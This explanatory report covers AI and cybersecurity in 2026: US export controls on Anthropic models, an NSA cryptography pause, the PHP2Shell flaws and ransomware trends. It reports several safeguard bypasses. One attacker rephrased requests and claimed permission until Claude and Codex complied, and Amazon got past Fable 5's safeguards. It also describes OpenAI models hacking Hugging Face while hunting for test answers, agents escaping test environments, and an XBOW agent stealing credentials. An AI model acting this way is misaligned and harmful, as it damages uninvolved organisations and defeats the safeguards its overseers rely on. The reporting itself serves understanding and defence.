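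Much of the list matches Anthropic's own advice, and following it would help a business defend itself whichever AI model an attacker uses. But the agencies had no power to make businesses follow the list, and they offered no money to those that couldn't afford to.

Uren took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep hacking abilities away from criminals. The agencies did not say this themselves, but they also did not ask for restrictions on models. When they published their advice, one of the five governments was enforcing the strictest restriction of the year.

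### Anthropic's position in Washington

In April, Anthropic was briefing parts of the US government about Mythos while fighting another part in court. It had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In the week of the bank meeting, an appeals court declined to suspend the label.

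On stage, Clark played down Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon. Semafor reported that he called it "a narrow contracting dispute" that should not get in the way of national security, and that he promised Anthropic would talk to the government about its next models too. Walden wrote that the company had briefed the cybersecurity agency CISA, as well as CAISI. Clark's position was awkward but reasonable, because officials responsible for protecting banks and power grids needed to know what the model could do despite the conflict.

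On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

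### The order of 12 June

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. It set up a clearinghouse for information about software flaws and a voluntary process for AI companies to work with the government before releasing powerful models. Ten days later, the government used compulsion instead of relying on voluntary cooperation.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either model. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would shut off both models for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users'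 nationality in real time.

Anthropic said it was recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Amazon's cloud business withdrew the models from all its customers worldwide, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. People could still use Anthropic's other models, but the defenders Anthropic had approved to use Mythos 5 also lost access to it.

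Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) pointed out the odd result that the Pentagon considered Anthropic too dangerous for the government's own use, while the Commerce Department considered its models too dangerous for foreigners.

#### The stated reason

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). Officials gave reporters a more immediate reason: another company had found a way around the safeguards.

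Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identifies the other company as Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the demonstration code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

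If that is right, the order only denied hackers what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in the results. However, it reports that CAISI's researchers also tested the safeguards and judged them extremely strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

A senior administration official, however, blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and said the company had been unwilling to deal with the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. An official might also reasonably worry about a bypass that did little harm by itself. If one outside team could get past the safeguards within days of launch, another might reach the abilities Anthropic most wanted to block. Anthropic itself had said that someone would probably find a broad bypass eventually.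 Still, the government had voluntary testing arrangements with the company and could have asked for a fix before cutting off every user.

#### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. He relied on one legal provision that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and another that covers goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

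According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export, provided they received no code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The law firm accepted that the fear of foreign spies had some basis in fact, but it found no precedent for using that fear to justify controls on every foreigner in every country.

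*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, reached a similar conclusion. A foreign user receives answers to questions but doesn't see the model's parameters or code. The government's best reply is that a foreign company could use those answers to copy the model's abilities through distillation. But the export rules treat finished programs more leniently than source code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program. By that logic, the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make each use of a model an export.

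A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the legal question probably remains open.

#### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted organisations from the controls, allowing them to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

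In *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) argued that the United States was now running a licensing system for powerful models while denying it, with officials apparently inventing the rules as they went. He thought the damage would last. Customers, especially in Europe, had learned that an American model could become unavailable overnight, and more businesses were talking about models they could download and keep, the best of which were Chinese.

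This is a serious objection to the order as a defence against hacking. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after Lutnick's letter, and he could not stop anyone from downloading it. GLM-5.2 was much weaker than Mythos 5 at building exploits, so the order did briefly keep something valuable from foreign users. But Anthropic had already restricted Mythos 5 to approved organisations and put Fable 5 behind safeguards.

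### What Anthropic promised afterwards

Anthropic did not oppose government control in principle. It had said in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that was open, fair and based on technical facts. When the controls ended, it offered four things voluntarily:

- The government could test important new models and their safeguards before release.
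- Anthropic would quickly tell officials about serious bypasses and misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would help write a common standard for the industry.

It also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would consider how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how hard it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale in June might have prevented the shutdown, but someone other than Anthropic would also have needed to judge Anthropic's scores.

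OpenAI also agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without a formal order (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). After what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, a company could feel it had little choice but to agree.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In December, public attention moved from flaws in software to flaws in encryption. When a customer enters a card number on the shoe shop's website, the browser scrambles it so that nobody can read it on the way. This protection depends on mathematical problems that computers can't solve in a reasonable time. One patch fixes a programmer's mistake in the order page, but a weakness in the mathematics means switching every program that relies on it to a different method.

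Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast on this kind of mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). That alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the research.

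The NSA asked the companies to stop. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said all three had paused. One said that Anthropic had paused in October and that Google's work had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that all three had complied.

On 2 December the NSA publicly advised moving immediately to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The price of bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell sharply. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography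 by mid-2027, instead of several years later.

The companies announced no pause in the statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*) and were limiting what their models would do for people trying to break widely used encryption. Both safeguards are voluntary and address a real danger, but they concern code-breaking and would do nothing about the kind of software flaw that Mythos Preview had found in April.

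The NSA was also considering firmer rules, under which AI staff doing sensitive cryptography might need government security clearances and the agency might see important discoveries first. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. Compulsory rules would be the toughest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption programs and eventually failed.

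OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions. The security expert Christopher Soghoian thought the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research.

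Their objection is strong if the pause lasts. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A short pause is easier to defend because it gives organisations time to start replacing the weak encryption before anyone explains how to attack it. The clearance rule could also shut out foreign cryptographers, some of whom might lose access to their own classified work.

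VandeHei reported that the NSA was examining unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. He approved of the caution but compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the voluntary system had more force than it appeared, and outsiders could not judge whether officials were using it well.

### The European Commission's plans

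The European Commission's powers are binding and public. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked them how they test and contain their models.

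These investigations would cover hacking by the companies' own agents, and only indirectly criminals who use AI. Even the agents' hacking may be hard to regulate, because the AI Act exempts research and some lawyers told reporters that the exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could regulate a model once it was on sale in Europe, but not the experiments in which it had escaped.

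## Have attackers used AI to do more damage since?

Attackers used AI in 2026, and some probably broke into more organisations than they could have without it. Ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, reached record levels. But it was already growing quickly before April, and nobody has shown how much of the growth is due to AI.

News reports often group together three kinds of events, and only the first involved people trying to do harm. Criminals and spies used AI to attack people. Researchers used it to find flaws in PHP, the software behind most websites, and news of the flaws got out before the patch was ready. AI agents also broke into real companies during tests that were supposed to be safe.

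### Attackers were using AI before Mythos Preview

In November 2025, five months before Clark's talk, Anthropic disclosed that hackers sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude in a spying campaign. They had told Claude they worked for a security company and were testing its networks. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the AI agent reportedly did most of the work, from scouting the targets to taking the data. Only a few of the dozens of attacks succeeded. Some independent researchers doubted that an AI agent could do so much by itself, and Anthropic published too little detail to settle the matter.

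CSIS considers a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies more typical. One capable hacker directed every stage but used ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to scout hundreds of servers and improve exploits faster. Claude Code refused at first, but the hacker got past this and was attacking real systems within 40 minutes.

Security researchers found a server that another attacker had left open to the internet. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (22 April 2026) describes an operation that scanned millions of targets for one known flaw and exploited it more than 900 times. The attacker used Claude Code and another agent program, OpenClaw, to help run it. The flaw dated from 2025, so the attacker relied on people who had not installed a patch.

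The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 is the best example of what AI can do for someone with little skill. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes how the models researched the companies' exposed systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits and collected the data. When a model objected, he reworded the request less aggressively and repeated that he had permission, which worked every time. Researchers at OALABS learned his full name because he edited his CV on the server he was attacking from.

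Both models came out in late 2025 and were far less capable than Mythos Preview. Uren thinks he could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a private computer.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research institute RAND, supports the idea that hacking now takes less skill, which one careless hacker isn't enough to establish. RAND gave novices and people with technical backgrounds eight hours to solve hard hacking puzzles using the best chatbots of August 2025, and both groups found the puzzles very difficult. RAND says people with no security expertise can now solve all of them in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. It thinks novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. RAND adds that puzzles like these don't account for any help AI gives defenders.

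### Cases that came to light after April

On 11 May Google announced that it had caught a major cybercrime group using AI to find a zero-day and planning to exploit it on a large scale. Insurance Journal describes this as the first known case. The case matters because most other attackers in the public record used AI to exploit known flaws, which potential victims could have patched.

Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations* describes a cybercrime group that attacks vulnerable web servers. Talos, Cisco's research arm, found AI-written instructions for breaking in, along with scripts for automating exploits and keeping access afterwards. Talos discovered the group in early 2026, so this is another case that began before Mythos Preview became public.

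In October the security company VULONE described the busiest single operator so far. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* counts 66 AI-driven operations in 16 days, about four a day, against governments and industry in Asia. The operations reached 48 systems. One person without AI would struggle to keep up that pace, though a small team might manage it.

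None of these attackers is known to have used Mythos Preview. The cases show that older or publicly available models were already useful to criminals.

### The PHP emergency

The programming language PHP runs about 70 per cent of websites. In August the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find a critical flaw in it, in work paid for by OpenAI's Patch the Planet project. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that researchers at Wiz, which belongs to Google, independently found two flaws weeks later with Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

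The engineer Mihail Kirov writes in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that he reported two problems in the same part of PHP after an audit in 2024, one of them only as a crash. Within six weeks in 2026, three separate teams built attacks that exploited this defect. PHP's developers had not changed the code in the meantime, but it had become much easier to examine.

Calif was more cautious about crediting AI. It had used only publicly available models and no special tools, and it thought knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

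Developers then spent about ten weeks preparing a fix in secret, changing some 200 files and adding more than 10,000 lines of code. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes how news of the flaws leaked on 20 October. The flaws' identification numbers appeared on forums with the maximum severity score of 10, although the real score was 9.2. Calif then published a video of its own exploit by mistake. The next morning, the company Chainguard released software that already contained the fix, which could have helped attackers work out what was wrong. These were all human errors, but secrecy mattered more than it once would have. *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) explains that the companies wanted to publish the flaws and patches together because AI models can write exploits so quickly.

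The cyber security agencies of the European Union and Britain advised organisations to take systems offline. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the widespread downtime was a precaution and doesn't show that anyone had hacked the sites. If the shopkeeper took the shop offline for the day, it lost a day's sales without being hacked.

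PHP's developers released the patches at 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

### Did anyone exploit the PHP flaws?

Somebody had tried to exploit the flaw four days earlier, on 17 October. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) records that Amazon found the attempt on one of the decoy servers it runs to attract attackers. Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaw. The attacker may have heard about it from someone or found it independently, as Wiz had. More attempts followed in the early hours of 21 October, apparently from several attackers, but Amazon could not tell whether any would have worked on a real system.

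*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that activity rose sharply once the patches were out, and that many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP. By 26 October a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses in 70 countries, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

In SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs warned against confusing many attempts with an exploit that works on one server, or with an attack that succeeds on many servers. There were many attempts, and Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 that succeeded, but only on decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack. Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency, because it couldn't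 confirm how they had got in.

There were few victims, partly because an exploit had to suit the particular server and partly because hosting companies acted quickly. DreamHost, for example, had updated its whole network by 22 October. The flaws were still dangerous, because the chief executive of the security firm Trail of Bits said the firm's private exploit worked on servers with ordinary settings.

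The most serious reported attack took place mainly on 23 and 24 October. Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes an attacker who took full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, gives the number as 24 and explains that they were firewalls, which are meant to keep intruders out. The attacker had narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240.

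The attacker did nothing on 22 of the firewalls except leave a way to return later. The other two appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The attacker stole login details from that organisation and probably still had access to it. The American cybersecurity agency CISA declined to comment on the report.

Dream attributes the attack to a Chinese group, partly because the attacker used Chinese AI models. Investigators found that DeepSeek and Kimi had played some part and that Claude Code was on the attacker's system. This is weak evidence that AI made the attack possible. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert who was following the PHP attacks, thought a known group that often targets firewalls was responsible, so the attackers probably already had plenty of skill. Dream also sells an AI tool for finding vulnerabilities, so it has some commercial interest in a story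 about AI.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking on 3 December whether the industry had overreacted in "Black October". The small number of known victims isn't enough by itself to tell, because the shutdowns and quick patching may have prevented others. Six weeks is also a short time to judge flaws that affect every version of PHP since 2012, including some that run inside devices their owners rarely update.

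### Break-ins by AI agents under test

An intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on 11 July. It reached the company's main database and stayed in its systems until Hugging Face shut it out two days later. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to the police, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts.

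OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model with some of their safeguards reduced. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, but they broke into it while looking for the answers to the test, and the company had to deal with the intrusion.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test sessions and found three cases in which Claude models had reached real organisations, according to Securonix's *Episode II*. Even at that low rate, about one in 47,000 sessions, a company that runs this many tests can expect more accidents unless it contains its models better.

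In an earlier case, reported in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the security testing company XBOW says it forgot to switch on an agent's safety limits during a laboratory test about seven months before. The agent broke into a system, stole login details and used them to explore the target's internal chat.

These accidents should be counted separately from criminal attacks. They show that the models could break into a real company, which tests on simulated networks can't prove. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* points out that the public could not use Sol's hacking abilities freely, and that no open-weight model was as good at the time. An ordinary criminal therefore could not easily have repeated the attack in July.

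### Why it is hard to blame AI

If the shoe shop's orders appear for sale online, the shopkeeper may learn that the thief got in with a stolen password. But the stolen data will look the same whether or not AI wrote the email that tricked an employee into revealing the password.

Investigators have traditionally looked for clues such as an attacker's coding habits, mistakes in a foreign language and working hours. CSIS explains that AI can remove all of these. Code written by the same model looks alike whoever asked for it, an AI-written email has no telltale mistakes, and agents can work at any hour. This makes it harder to identify both the attacker and the attacker's tools.

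The best evidence is a record of what the attacker asked the model to do. In *Keep going bro, you've got this*, Cisco Talos researchers explain that they have collected many such logs from attackers who left them exposed. Some of these attackers had used AI to write sophisticated malicious code. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers ranged from novices to experts and mostly used closed models.

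This evidence comes mainly from attackers who made mistakes. The hacker with the CV, VULONE's operator and the attacker behind the 900 exploits all left their files where others could find them. More careful attackers are probably missing from the record. Closed models may also be overrepresented in the logs, because Talos found the logs on machines running programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini.

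The developer of a closed model can also search its own records, which is how OpenAI could identify its models as the source of the intrusion at Hugging Face. Nobody keeps such records for a downloaded model. If criminals switch to open-weight models, the number of known AI attacks could fall even as the real number rises.

Even clear proof that an attacker used AI doesn't show how much difference the AI made. The security company CrowdStrike reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89 per cent from 2024 to 2025. But a gang that attacked 100 companies each year and started using AI in 2025 could add 100 attacks to that count without doing any more harm. CSIS notes that most of the attacks used existing methods.

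CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gives an even more striking figure in its headline. "Linked to" could mean that an AI agent ran the whole attack, which would be a new danger, or that a criminal had a chatbot correct the spelling in an email, which would make a common crime slightly easier.

### Ransomware before and after April

Ransomware has the longest run of figures because gangs often name their victims on their own websites to pressure them. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) and *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) report separate counts that both reached a record in the third quarter of 2026. The table also includes earlier figures from Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* and Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, and figures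 from Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report*.

| Period | Who counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Chainalysis | Victims up 50% on 2024; payments down 8% to $820 million |
| January to June 2026 | Flashpoint | 6,256 victims, up 45% on the first half of 2025 |
| July to September 2026 | Comparitech | 2,627 claimed attacks, a record |
| July to September 2026 | Check Point | 2,830 victims, a record |
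| July to September 2026 | Beazley Security | Reported incidents up 38% on the previous quarter |

These companies count victims differently. Flashpoint's total for the first half of the year averages 3,128 a quarter, which is higher than Check Point's record. Comparing one company's figures with the other's therefore can't show that attacks fell.

Victim numbers grew by half in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, and at a similar rate in the first half of 2026. The record third quarter continued that rise, so a record was to be expected. Beazley Security's figure, a 38 per cent rise in a single quarter, looks more like an acceleration, but it comes from one company and quarterly numbers can fluctuate.

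The counts can also rise without more attacks. Gangs have less reason to name a victim that pays, so when fewer pay, more victims may appear on the gangs' websites.

Money is a better measure of damage, but the figures are published late. Chainalysis counted $820 million in ransom payments for 2025, and that total was likely to approach or exceed $900 million as it identified more. Comparable totals for 2026 won't be available until the year ends. Ransom payments also leave out most of the harm. The Record reports that one attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the total ransoms Chainalysis counted.

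### How attackers got in

If AI was helping criminals exploit software flaws, the share of attacks that begin with one should rise. Among ransomware cases where Beazley Security could tell how the attacker got in, the share that began with the attacker exploiting an external service, for example through a flaw in a system connected to the internet, doubled to 28 per cent in the third quarter.

Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* found the opposite. Sophos, a security company, surveyed 2,158 security and technology managers whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous 12 months. Exploited vulnerabilities caused 18 per cent of the attacks, down 14 percentage points from a year earlier. Malicious email and phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords or other information, together caused half.

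Both results may be right. The Sophos survey covers a year, much of it probably before April, while Beazley Security's figures cover only the summer and a different group of victims. The increase in Beazley Security's figures is the best statistical sign so far that attackers are exploiting more flaws, but another quarter or two of data would make it much more convincing.

The survey also suggests that much of the damage from AI may come through email. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times more likely to click on phishing emails written by AI than on ordinary ones, according to CSIS. A thief who can pose as the shoe shop's bank in a convincing email doesn't need a zero-day, and patching the order page won't block the attack.

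### Less time to install a patch

Before April, attackers were already taking less time to start exploiting newly published flaws, and two cases since then fit that trend. WordPress, a popular program for running websites, published a security update on Friday 17 July. The security company ELLIO recorded the first probe of its decoys at 08:12 UTC the next morning. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* reports that mass exploitation was under way within 48 hours of the update. A site owner who waited until Monday to install it would have been exposed to the first wave of attacks.

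With PHP, the first known attempt came four days before the patch. But two famous flaws can't show how the average has changed, because attackers choose the most valuable flaws first and security companies watch those most closely. CSIS adds that attackers now begin scanning for some newly announced flaws within minutes. AI could speed up the next step, turning the patch into an exploit, but ELLIO's timing data can't show whether the WordPress attackers used AI.

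### Were the early fears overstated?

In May, many security professionals told reporters that a model like Mythos Preview would not immediately let criminals do things they couldn't already do. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, said in Insurance Journal's report that "our adversaries have gotten really good without AI". She said ransomware gangs could already complete an attack in under an hour, and that most threats did not rely on AI.

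Judging by the following six months, they were mostly right about the immediate danger. The known attackers used AI mainly to do familiar things faster, or to do things that more skilled hackers could already do. The PHP flaws gave criminals an unusually good opportunity, but few attacks are known to have succeeded, and experienced hackers probably carried out the most serious one.

The professionals' judgement looks less reliable about who can attack. The man who broke into 14 companies needed so little skill that it is less reassuring to hear that expert hackers were already good. Google announced that criminals had used AI to find a zero-day nine days before the professionals' comments appeared, so at least one of the feared uses had already begun.

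Some of the protection they described was also temporary. In May, the cost and computing power needed to run Mythos Preview limited who could use it, but Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected people to solve that problem "pretty quickly". By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. By the start of December, attackers had therefore had such a model for only about three months, and some of what they did in that time may not be known yet.
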